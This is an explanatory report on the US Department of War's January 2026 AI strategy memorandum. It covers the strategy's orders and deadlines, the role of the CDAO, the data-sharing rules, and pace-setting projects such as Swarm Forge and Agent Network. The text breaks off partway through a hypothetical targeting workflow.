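# The Pentagon's January 2026 AI Strategy: "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance"

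## What is the strategy, and what came before it?

The "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" is a six-page memorandum signed on 9 January 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense. In it, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to treat speed in adopting artificial intelligence as decisive. The memorandum went to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run military operations) and the directors of the defense agencies and field activities.

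Most of the memorandum concerns commercial AI. Hegseth wants the department to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and to replace them about as fast as private laboratories release new ones. One of the seven flagship projects is to build AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Hegseth also wants faster authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it may run on a government network. He wants models without restrictive usage policies, an AI company's rules on what customers may not do with its products.

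Published accounts disagree about the strategy's date. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* says Hegseth signed it on 12 January, but the memorandum itself (Department of War, 2026) is stamped 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also dates the memorandum to the 9th and the speech announcing it to the 12th. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, the department released the text only on the evening of Monday 12 January, which probably explains the discrepancy.

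Hegseth gave the speech that day at Starbase, the SpaceX launch site in Texas, during a tour with the company's chief executive, Elon Musk. Two other memoranda came out with the strategy. One put the department's scattered innovation offices under a single chief technology officer, and the other broke up Advana, a large internal data platform. Hegseth also announced that Grok, the model of Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil, the department's in-house generative AI service. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reported that he confirmed the plan despite a global backlash over Grok, which had let users create sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent.

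The Department of Defense is also called the Department of War. On 5 September 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14347, which allows the department to use that name, and the Secretary of Defense to use "Secretary of War", as secondary titles in correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), keeps the statutory names controlling until the law changes. Vincent (2026) noted in late November, in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that a formal change requires an act of Congress. Both names therefore refer to the same institution, and statutes about the Department of Defense apply to it under either name.

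### The earlier strategies and principles

The department was using AI well before Hegseth arrived. In 2017 it began Maven, a project to identify objects in imagery and video. In 2018 it wrote its first AI strategy, which it made public in February 2019 (DOD CIO, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019). In that strategy, the department set out to move AI from scattered experiments into wide use, with a new central body as the focal point. It also committed to leading in military ethics and AI safety.

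That central body was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in June 2018 to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and to run large joint efforts of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists the early efforts, which dealt with predictive maintenance, disaster relief, troop health and business process reform rather than agents for the kill chain.

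In February 2020 the department adopted five AI Ethical Principles, an attempt to say what it would owe to the public and to its own troops when it used the technology. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from a research center at Georgetown University, gives them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The words have specific meanings:

- **Responsible:** people exercise judgment over AI systems and remain answerable for them.
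- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to limit unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within those uses.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off.

Principles of this kind do not tell program managers specifically what to do, and CSET judged them insufficient for putting responsible AI into practice across development, acquisition and operations. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, tried to address this in a May 2021 memorandum that reaffirmed the principles and set out six tenets for what the department now called Responsible AI. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists them as governance, warfighter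 trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. The tenets identify where in the bureaucracy the work would have to be done. "Warfighter trust", for example, meant training and testing, so that troops would know when to rely on a system.

A year later Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) announced on 22 June. The Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to a named office. That count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The report also found that the office in charge still had staffing and collaboration problems in carrying out the program.

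The 2023 Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, the last of the earlier documents, put data quality and governance first, on the premise that AI is only as good as its data. It let each part of the department proceed according to its own assessment of its readiness. Hegseth's approach is nearly the opposite, with common deadlines and a monthly ranking of projects by speed and impact.

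Even so, the 2026 memorandum repealed none of these documents by name. In it, Hegseth told the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the new directives. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which came out after the memorandum, cites both the 2023 and 2026 strategies as its authority. On data, Hegseth relied directly on the previous administration's work. The "Data Decrees" that he ordered every component to obey come from a May 2021 memorandum. He added enforcement by giving any office that refuses a request for data seven days to justify the refusal.

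### The mandate from the White House

Hegseth opened the memorandum with a quotation from Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. The quoted sentence makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The rest of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mostly reverses President Joe Biden's AI policy. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and he told agencies to identify what they had done under it and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order contains no instructions specific to the military.

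The plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, does have a section on the Department of Defense. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) picked out the main items:

- a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems;
- a list of the department's workflows that it should automate first;
- agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency;
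- training programs, including at the Senior Military Colleges.

Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommendations in the plan that mention the department and pointed out that the plan, unlike an executive order, does not direct anyone to act.

The plan also balances speed and caution more evenly than the memorandum does. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives the full text, calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" while keeping their use of it "secure and reliable". It recommends that the department keep refining its Responsible AI toolkits. It also proposes a research program on interpretability and control, on the grounds that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Hegseth declared the memorandum "aligned with" the plan, and parts of it plainly are, such as the demand for models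 without ideological bias. But the memorandum omits the phrase "secure and reliable" and the research on interpretability.

President Trump set the strategy's general direction, and the Department of War's launch release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, called the strategy "mandated by President Trump". But the order sets a goal and the plan offers advice. The memorandum's most contested provisions are Hegseth's own, including the 30-day target for new models, the board that can waive internal rules and the contract clause allowing "any lawful use".

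### The office in charge

Most of the work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, an abbreviation also used for its head. Its place in the hierarchy has changed several times. Its predecessor, the Joint AI Center, was first under the department's Chief Information Officer. In December 2021 Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, and the CDAO took over in 2022. It combined the Joint AI Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer, Maven and Advana, as DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) recounts. Hicks later said the direct line was meant to give the new office power.

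It lasted until 14 August 2025, when her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO down a level, to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. In a statement six days later, CDAO (2025) presented the move as carrying out the AI Action Plan's "directive" to drive adoption. But the plan contains only recommendations and, as DefenseScoop had noticed, never mentions the CDAO. Feinberg himself had more practical aims. He wanted to put research, engineering and deployment under one official and make long-term responsibility for the department's big AI platforms clearer.

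The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed the Joint AI Center, thought the rest of the department would take it as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, is a precedent that supports his view. It once reported to the same Under Secretary. Senior officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence", and Congress passed a law requiring the unit to report directly to the Secretary.

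The January memorandum at least partly contradicts Shanahan's reading. Hegseth gave the CDAO seven flagship projects and authority to direct the release of data from across the department, with monthly reports to Feinberg as well as Michael, so AI was hardly a low priority. But the office did lose independence. A component that denies a data request answers to Michael, who also sets up the board that waives rules. Shanahan told Breaking Defense in January that he liked the rationale for the alignment but expected friction, because the lines between Michael's office and the bodies beneath it had blurred.

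At Starbase, Hegseth also named Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the new head of the CDAO. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and on 13 November the department announced that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which reproduces much of the announcement, quotes Stanley calling the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going".

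The new name does not reflect a change in the technology. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human ability, but according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order defines its terms to cover the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI. Programs, solicitations and partnerships continue as before. The website redesign had a more practical effect. Vincent found that the new site lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, while earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven, which is awkward because Hegseth's strategy rests on "single accountable leaders".

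### Trust or process

Hicks and Hegseth both wanted the department to adopt AI faster, but they differed over what was slowing it down. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) argues that a framework for Responsible AI "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy - and enables us to move faster". The reasoning is that commanders will not risk lives on a system they do not trust, and that testing and clear accountability give them grounds for trust, so early work on safety leads to greater use later. The foreword extends the argument to allies, who must also be willing to fight alongside American systems.

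Hegseth blamed the delay on approvals. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers" he listed data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, speaking at Starbase, described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He also declared that "gone are the days of equitable AI", dismissing by name one of the five principles of 2020. His complaint is especially persuasive for frontier models, because laboratories now replace their best models within months. If approval takes a year, troops receive an outdated model, however much they trust it.

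Hicks and Hegseth differed sharply on test and evaluation. Hicks saw it as a source of trust, and so of speed, while Hegseth listed it among the obstacles. Which of them was right depends partly on whether AI reaches the troops late because users hesitate or because paperwork is slow. The White House's Action Plan lists both kinds of problem among the reasons large organizations adopt AI slowly, citing distrust of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear governance and risk standards. Nine months after the memorandum, GAO still held Hicks's view, writing that the department must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it".

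## What does the strategy order, and with what force?

Hegseth uses the words "I direct", or a slight variant, about fifteen times in the memorandum's six pages. Those sentences are orders, and so are several others that give a named official a task. The rest is mostly exhortation, such as the statements that "speed wins", that military AI is a race, and that 2026 is the year to raise the bar. Nobody can obey or violate these statements, but they can still influence officials who have discretion. For example, Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A manager deciding whether to hold a launch for another month of tests will know from this that launching now is easier to defend.

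The table lists the orders in the Department of War memorandum. Only eight have fixed calendar dates, which Hegseth set by counting from the signing on 9 January.

| Order | Who must act | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least three projects to "fast-follow" the pace-setting projects | Each military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity | 8 February (30 days) |
| Deliver current data catalogs to the CDAO | Military departments and other components | 8 February (30 days) |
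| Open equivalent access to intelligence data | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | 8 February (30 days) |
| Appoint an AI Integration Lead | Each service chief and combatant commander | 8 February (30 days) |
| Submit AI hiring and talent plans | Each component | 10 March (60 days), with a decision up to 30 days later |
| Set benchmarks for model objectivity | CDAO | 9 April (90 days) |
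| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 8 July (180 days) |
| Hold first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | Project leaders and the units that will use the results | 9 July (six months) |
| Justify any refusal of a CDAO data request | The component that refuses | Within 7 days, from 9 January on |
| Field new AI models within 30 days of their public release | CDAO, with vendors | Continuing |
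| Convene the Barrier Removal Board | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Monthly, no start date |
| Rank AI projects by speed and impact, and report progress | CDAO | Monthly |
| Report on the services' AI warfighting concepts | A senior official of the Joint Staff | Quarterly |
| Set metrics for deployment speed and cycle time | CDAO | No date |
| Set metrics for AI usage and mission impact | CDAO | No date |
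| Set criteria for robust experimentation with AI | CDAO | No date |
| Bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum | CDAO | No date |
| Enforce modular open architectures | Program managers who buy AI | No date |
| Use special hiring and pay authorities | The whole department | No date |
| Review the funding of exercises that lack AI | Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | No date |

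Three days later, Hegseth set a deadline for one of the undated orders. In his Starbase speech, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he told the CDAO to define the speed metrics within 30 days, which would be 11 February.

### Computing power and money

Computing is the most expensive item in the memorandum and among the least binding. Hegseth writes that the department "will invest substantial resources" in it, from data centers to "the edge", meaning the equipment troops have with them in the field. He gives no amount or deadline and puts no official in charge. He expects private companies to pay much of the cost, since they are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. The department is to work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centers and to use the computing platform of Trump's Genesis Mission,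 a program for AI in science. At Starbase, Hegseth said Trump had ordered data centers built on military land, and he named Google, AWS, Oracle, SpaceX and Microsoft as partners.

Hegseth names three sources of money for the strategy as a whole: the AI funding that the services and other components already have; the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025; and a Joint Acceleration Reserve. He describes the reserve as "expanded budget withhold" flexibility, which presumably means money that the department's leaders hold back from its components and can then redirect. He gives no amount for any of the three. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), a market analysis for contractors, reports only that the strategy "alludes to" the last two. In the speech, Hegseth also cited a $1.5 trillion defense budget for fiscal year 2027, but that was a proposal Trump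 had posted on social media a few days earlier.

### Data

The orders on data are much more exact. Every component had to send the CDAO its data catalog by 8 February. The catalog lists the component's datasets and systems, the interfaces other software can use to reach them, and how to get access. The catalogs cover every classification level and are "federated", meaning each component keeps its own data and its own index.

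The CDAO can then direct the release of any department data to users who have a security clearance and a "valid purpose", if the release follows security guidelines. An office that wants to withhold data must justify that to Under Secretary Michael, who settles the matter or takes it to Deputy Secretary Feinberg. Hegseth did not define "valid purpose" or say who decides whether a user has one. His speech went further than the memorandum, warning that Feinberg could reassign or fire staff, or withhold funds, "within the statutory limits".

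There is a good case for this pressure. Hegseth complained that two decades of operational data sit in separate program databases, where operators and engineers can't find them. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI will succeed unless the department gets "our own data house in order".

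Sharing data widely also makes it easier to steal. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, puts forced data sharing first among three plausible reasons the strategy could fail. Forced sharing enlarges the attack surface and the counterintelligence risk, especially if security engineering does not keep up. Hegseth's conditions on who may ask for data only partly address this, because a spy with a clearance and a plausible purpose would meet them.

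The problem persisted nine months later. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memorandum of 5 October in which Feinberg blamed faulty classification for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". The CDAO's power to release data does little to help, because people without the matching clearance cannot see an overclassified document, however good their reasons. Feinberg therefore ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. If it works, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Air Force had earlier estimated the department's backlog at roughly 140 million paper pages.

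Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over-classification and stovepipes. But he thought it could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could work out secrets by combining many individually harmless releases.

### People, architectures and projects to copy

The "special hiring and pay authorities" are existing exceptions to normal civil service rules. Hegseth ordered every component of the department to use them, along with newer programs such as Tech Force, which brings technologists from industry and academia into government. He did not create a new pay scale, which would generally take an act of Congress. Each component had to send a plan for hiring and developing AI staff to the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who could approve, reject or change it.

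An AI Integration Lead in each service and combatant command is to develop AI tools alongside ways of fighting with them, so that commanders do not simply add new software to old tactics. The Joint Staff official who oversees the services' part in this work reports directly to Hegseth.

Modular open architecture means building a system from parts with published interfaces, so that the department can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Hegseth wants documentation good enough for an outside company to connect its product "without prime contractor support". This is meant to keep the department from depending on the company that built the original system, and to let it swap in better AI models as soon as the market produces them. GovWin expects this to weaken the large contractors' hold on programs. Holland & Knight advised contractors to settle their data and software rights carefully,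 because they will face pressure to expose interfaces while protecting trade secrets. Program managers can demand open interfaces in new contracts, but existing contracts entitle them only to what the vendor agreed to provide.

The "fast-follow" order is meant to spread the benefits of seven pace-setting projects across a department of three million people. The CDAO must immediately make whatever those projects unlock, such as a data connection or a reusable security approval, available to everyone else. Each component must then pick at least three projects of its own to follow them. The three military departments and eleven combatant commands would together have at least 42 projects, not counting those of the defense agencies and field activities.

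FPRI considers this a plausible way to get ahead of China, since a few demonstrators would clear the common obstacles and the rest of the department would have to copy them. One weakness is that the components choose their own projects. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, so an office could probably meet the order by relabeling three existing projects.

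### Rankings, budgets and the trouble with usage

Hegseth backed these orders with senior oversight and money. The leaders of the pace-setting projects show their progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. The CDAO ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. That list includes the fast-follow projects and the initiatives in a classified annex, which Hegseth sent separately. Decisions to fund or drop AI projects will rest "principally" on usage and mission impact.

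The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the department's chief budget analyst, also reviews the funding of any military exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. A review does not automatically lead to a cut, and Hegseth did not define "meaningfully". But the easiest way for a planner to avoid a review is to add some AI, whether or not it improves the exercise. A unit may also have a good reason to leave AI out, such as practicing how to fight with its networks jammed, and it would have to justify that to a budget office.

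Usage is by far the easier of the two measures to collect, and it has some merit. A tool that nobody uses has no military value, and a count of users will show this sooner than a contractor's briefing would. Hegseth's model is the commercial AI market, where companies succeed or fail depending on whether customers come back.

But those customers choose among rival products and spend their own money, while a soldier may have only one approved tool and a commander who wants to see it used. Heavy use then shows that the tool is available and that people have some reason to open it, but not that plans got better or that analysts made fewer mistakes. To learn that, the department would have to compare time taken, errors and results in similar units with and without the tool, which is slow work for officials who report every month. Usage figures also understate the value of systems that are rarely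 needed but very important when they are, such as a warning tool that goes years without issuing an alert.

The usage figure would be easy to inflate. A commander can order everyone to log in daily. An office can count accounts instead of active users, send routine emails through a chatbot, or let software agents generate thousands of queries that no person reads. Speed metrics can be inflated too, since a team can split one update into five or call a system "deployed" when a dozen people have it. These are risks rather than documented abuses, but the incentives are real. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*, the CDAO appointed an Air Force captain and an Army captain to lead a task force to raise use of the department's chatbot service. The CDAO also defines the usage metric and has to report on it.

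Mission impact is a better measure than usage, and Hegseth asked for it, but the CDAO has not published a definition. If the CDAO defines it well and gives it more weight than usage, most of these objections will no longer hold.

### The two companion memoranda

The two memoranda released with the strategy, also dated 9 January, deal with the organization behind it. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), issued on Feinberg's letterhead, splits Advana among three teams. One builds the War Data Platform, a common layer through which AI agents and other applications reach data. Another supports the department's financial audits. The third reviews the remaining applications and moves the useful ones to the new platform.

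Feinberg gave the CDAO 60 days to plan the new platform and review every existing application, and 120 days to formalize requirements, with a status report every 45 days. Mapes told Federal News Network that Advana had become a "victim of its own success", with many tools that served only a few users. The restructuring also ties AI to the goal of a clean audit of the whole department for fiscal year 2028, and the CDAO must give financial data priority alongside its work for warfighters.

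Hegseth himself issued the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). Michael is the department's single chief technology officer and chairs a new CTO Action Group, which replaces three coordinating councils. Six organizations now answer to him to some degree, including the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA (the department's advanced research agency). Each faces a yearly review of whether it "earns its place". The military departments had 90 days to brief him on how they would reorganize their laboratories and experimental units. Starting with the fiscal year 2028 budget, the executives who run groups of weapons programs must also set aside money to insert new technology quickly.

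Hegseth promised companies two points of contact in place of a confusing system. One office will describe the military's problems, and the Defense Innovation Unit will help programs adopt existing products. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, reform is needed, but the changes as written could weaken the industrial base unless the department resolves the uncertainty they leave.

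### What a memorandum can and cannot do

Federal law gives the Secretary authority, direction and control over the department, so the memorandum binds everyone in it, military or civilian. Hegseth or a successor can cancel it with another memorandum. The memorandum does not bind companies, which take on duties by signing contracts. It also cannot authorize spending that Congress has not funded or override a statute, which is why the Barrier Removal Board may waive only "non-statutory" requirements.

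At Starbase, Hegseth announced that the Defense Innovation Unit was a "field activity", a type of permanent defense organization, "effective today". But in the innovation memorandum, he only told Michael to prepare the papers for a certification to Congress. The 2024 defense appropriations act requires that certification before the change can happen. Michael supervises the unit's administration and resources, but the law still requires its director to report to the Secretary.

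In his speech, Hegseth also promised more budget flexibility than the law allows. He said the new technology funds would free improvements "from the constraints of yearly budget cycles". The Department of War text requires the funds to be "consistent with applicable appropriations law". The funds can make it easier to move money within a portfolio, but Congress still decides how much money there is and broadly what it is for.

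Orders also depend on whether other offices accept the authority of the official who enforces them, and the CDAO's authority was unclear for years. The Congressional Research Service notes that a February 2022 memorandum had to clarify the CDAO's role relative to other senior officials. The DoD Inspector General found that two of the office's founding policy documents were still drafts in June 2024, which left the rest of the department without a clear definition of the office's responsibilities. The CDAO has since received a formal charter, which GAO cites. Hegseth's memorandum strengthens the CDAO's powers, especially over data, but the office must use them on components that control their own budgets and staff.

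### Which deadlines the department has met

Public evidence of compliance is thin, and the best of it comes from the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* announced in April that the department had approved a plan to recruit, train and retain AI specialists, written in response to the strategy. The plan corresponds to the order on talent, but components had to submit their plans by 10 March, and the announcement does not establish whether the department met that deadline.

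The Department of the Air Force released new data and AI strategies on 20 April (*DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*). According to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, these plans include an enterprise data catalog and shift the Air Force's data and AI board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Hegseth's priorities have therefore spread to at least one military department, although a planned catalog is weaker evidence than a catalog delivered to the CDAO by 8 February.

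No list of fast-follow projects is publicly known, and the speed and usage metrics are not public. No officer is publicly known to hold the title of AI Integration Lead, though some commands may have given the job to someone already on staff. The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* reports that Ronzelle Green became the command's chief AI officer, but that post predates the memorandum. Officials told GAO that the CDAO's policy branch "plans to" write new AI rules or adjust existing ones, which suggests that this work is unfinished.

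The Advana reorganization has produced more results. Mapes described the split into three as done by May 2026. According to a department release carried by Newsroom America, the War Data Platform received an unmodified "SOC-1 Type 2" opinion on 3 September, meaning an outside auditor found without reservation that its financial controls had worked over a period of time. The opinion helps with the 2028 audit, but passing that audit will take much more.

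Components can carry out an internal order without telling the public, so a missing announcement does not prove a missed deadline. Checking whether deadlines were met has become harder because the redesign of the office's website also removed basic details of its current priorities, as Vincent reported. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal, but that openness about leadership during a transition "builds trust" and removing the information does the opposite.

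## What are the seven pace-setting projects, and what have they delivered?

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how quickly it could adopt AI. Three are for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for "enterprise" work, meaning administration and support. GenAI.mil, the in-house chatbot service, has the most users, with more than 1.2 million by April 2026. Troops and companies have flown drone swarms for Swarm Forge, and the department has launched Agent Network, but no official test results are publicly known for either. Public accounts of the other four rarely go beyond the official one-sentence descriptions.

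The memorandum sets the same working method for all seven projects. AFCEA's *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force* lists single accountable leaders, aggressive timelines, measurable outcomes and rapid iteration, in which failure speeds up learning. Each leader works with a partner organization. Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, told a conference in March that the projects should also reveal what slows delivery and which tools are ready for wider use across the force, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a round-up from a company that runs events for defense contractors.

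The accountable leaders are hard to identify from outside. An earlier version of the CDAO website listed Davey Gibian as deputy for warfighting, Rob Malpass as deputy for intelligence and David Jin as acting deputy for enterprise. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's principal deputy, oversaw all seven projects. The site also listed the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform, but no leader for any single pace-setting project. The three deputies may be the accountable leaders, each responsible for two or three projects.

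The last column of the table gives what Potomac Officers Club could report in August 2026.

| Project | Area | Aim | Reported by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find and spread new ways of fighting with AI, and against it | January demonstration; second event scheduled for June |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Use AI agents in planning, battle management and targeting | June announcement |
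| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulation with AI | Aim only |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours | Aim only |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Change how the United States deters adversaries | Aim only |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give all staff access to commercial AI models | 1.2 million users as of April |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for building and deploying office agents | Aim only |

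### Swarm Forge

The official description of Swarm Forge would cover almost any use of AI in combat, but the CDAO has so far applied it to drone swarms. Drones in a swarm share a network and coordinate with one another, so one person can direct many of them. In its solicitation to industry, the CDAO says the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robotic systems in large, coordinated numbers. It blames older equipment and slow purchasing, and says traditional research does not produce usable systems quickly enough.

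The CDAO's remedy is a quarterly field trial, called a Crucible, where military operators and companies work on hardware, software and tactics together. The product is a "validated swarm package", which includes the drones, the software that coordinates them, the controls and the tactics. Each package should be ready to move to an operational unit in 90 days or less.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) gives the technical requirements for the June trial. Each swarm needed at least four drones in the air at once, and products from several vendors had to work together. The CDAO also wanted decentralized control, so that losing one drone would not disable the rest, and navigation that works when an enemy jams GPS.

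The solicitation requires both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command". These are compatible if one person sets the mission and the drones divide up the work. But the CDAO also wanted to see swarms complete "Find, Fix, Finish" missions autonomously from end to end, and "finish" means destroying the target. The two requirements do not specify whether a person must approve each target or only the mission as a whole.

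The other requirement is "in-field learning", which would let a swarm adjust its target recognition during a mission. Recognition software gives each object a confidence score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more real tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. Changing the threshold helps when the enemy starts using camouflage or decoys, but the swarm may then behave differently in combat than it did when testers approved it.

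The first public demonstration took place on 8 January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida, the day before Hegseth signed the strategy. Troops launched four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three to their targets. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reported a defense official's statement that one operator had commanded three types of drone over a common communication system. Special operations forces, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal personnel took part, using technology from Auterion, Kraken Kinetics and SINE Engineering.

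The official did not specify, when asked, whether or how the swarm had used AI. Conventional software can make three drones follow a leader, so the demonstration is evidence that different drones can coordinate, but not that they used much AI. The demonstration was also small. Nathan Ecelbarger, president of the U.S. National Drone Association, which helped run the event, said commanders could face swarms of hundreds or more, and that how to handle them was still an open question.

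The second event, Crucible 2, was scheduled for 22 to 26 June at the same camp. The CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, according to Jamison (2026), *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. They included large contractors such as Lockheed Martin, as well as Anduril, Shield AI, Palantir and the European company Helsing. All 25 were to receive contracts to continue the work, but some would only observe the event, so fewer than 25 probably flew. The partners included U.S. Special Operations Command and the Defense Innovation Unit.

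No department account of the results is publicly known. Lockheed Martin (2026) wrote in September that its swarm software had been "demonstrated" at the June Crucible in offensive and defensive roles. It gave no figures, and the company has an interest in making its software look good. The same release gives much more detail about a separate Army exercise, in which a defensive swarm kept working when two of its drones briefly lost their connection. Similar details from the Crucible would help outsiders judge Swarm Forge.

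Swarm Forge does not by itself supply the missing inventory, which is closer to the purpose of the separate Drone Dominance Program. Edwards (2026) reported in June that the department had accepted a first batch of drones under that program and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services. The Swarm Forge solicitation also did not explain how the project would produce the missing doctrine. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which had new internal deadlines by early December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

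### Agent Network

Agent Network is supposed to shorten the time between the arrival of intelligence and a commander's decision. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can use other software. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, released on 25 June 2026, describes agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds.

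The CDAO leads Agent Network with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Palantir provides the underlying command-and-control technology, which also supports Maven. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users, so Agent Network starts with technology that is already in use. Lumbra, a newer company led by military and intelligence veterans, provides the software that coordinates the agents. Perez reported for MeriTalk, a government technology publication, that the first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department wants to offer agents through one common network instead of having each unit build its own tools.

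The department has not published a step-by-step workflow, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an enemy is threatening a shipping lane with truck-mounted missiles, and a US commander has to reopen the lane.

1. The commander sets the goal and the acceptable risk. A planning agent reads intelligence, weather, fuel and munitions data and drafts several campaign plans. Staff officers correct the drafts, and the commander chooses a plan.
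2. A second agent searches satellite images, intercepted signals and reports for the launchers. It flags a truck that has just entered a warehouse. An analyst decides whether the evidence justifies a closer look.
3. The agent suggests sending a surveillance drone to keep the truck in view. The officer who assigns the drones approves or refuses, since another unit would have to do without one.
4. A targeting agent assembles a file with the truck's location, the evidence that it is a launcher, the buildings nearby and any match with the list of protected sites. An intelligence officer and a military lawyer check the file.
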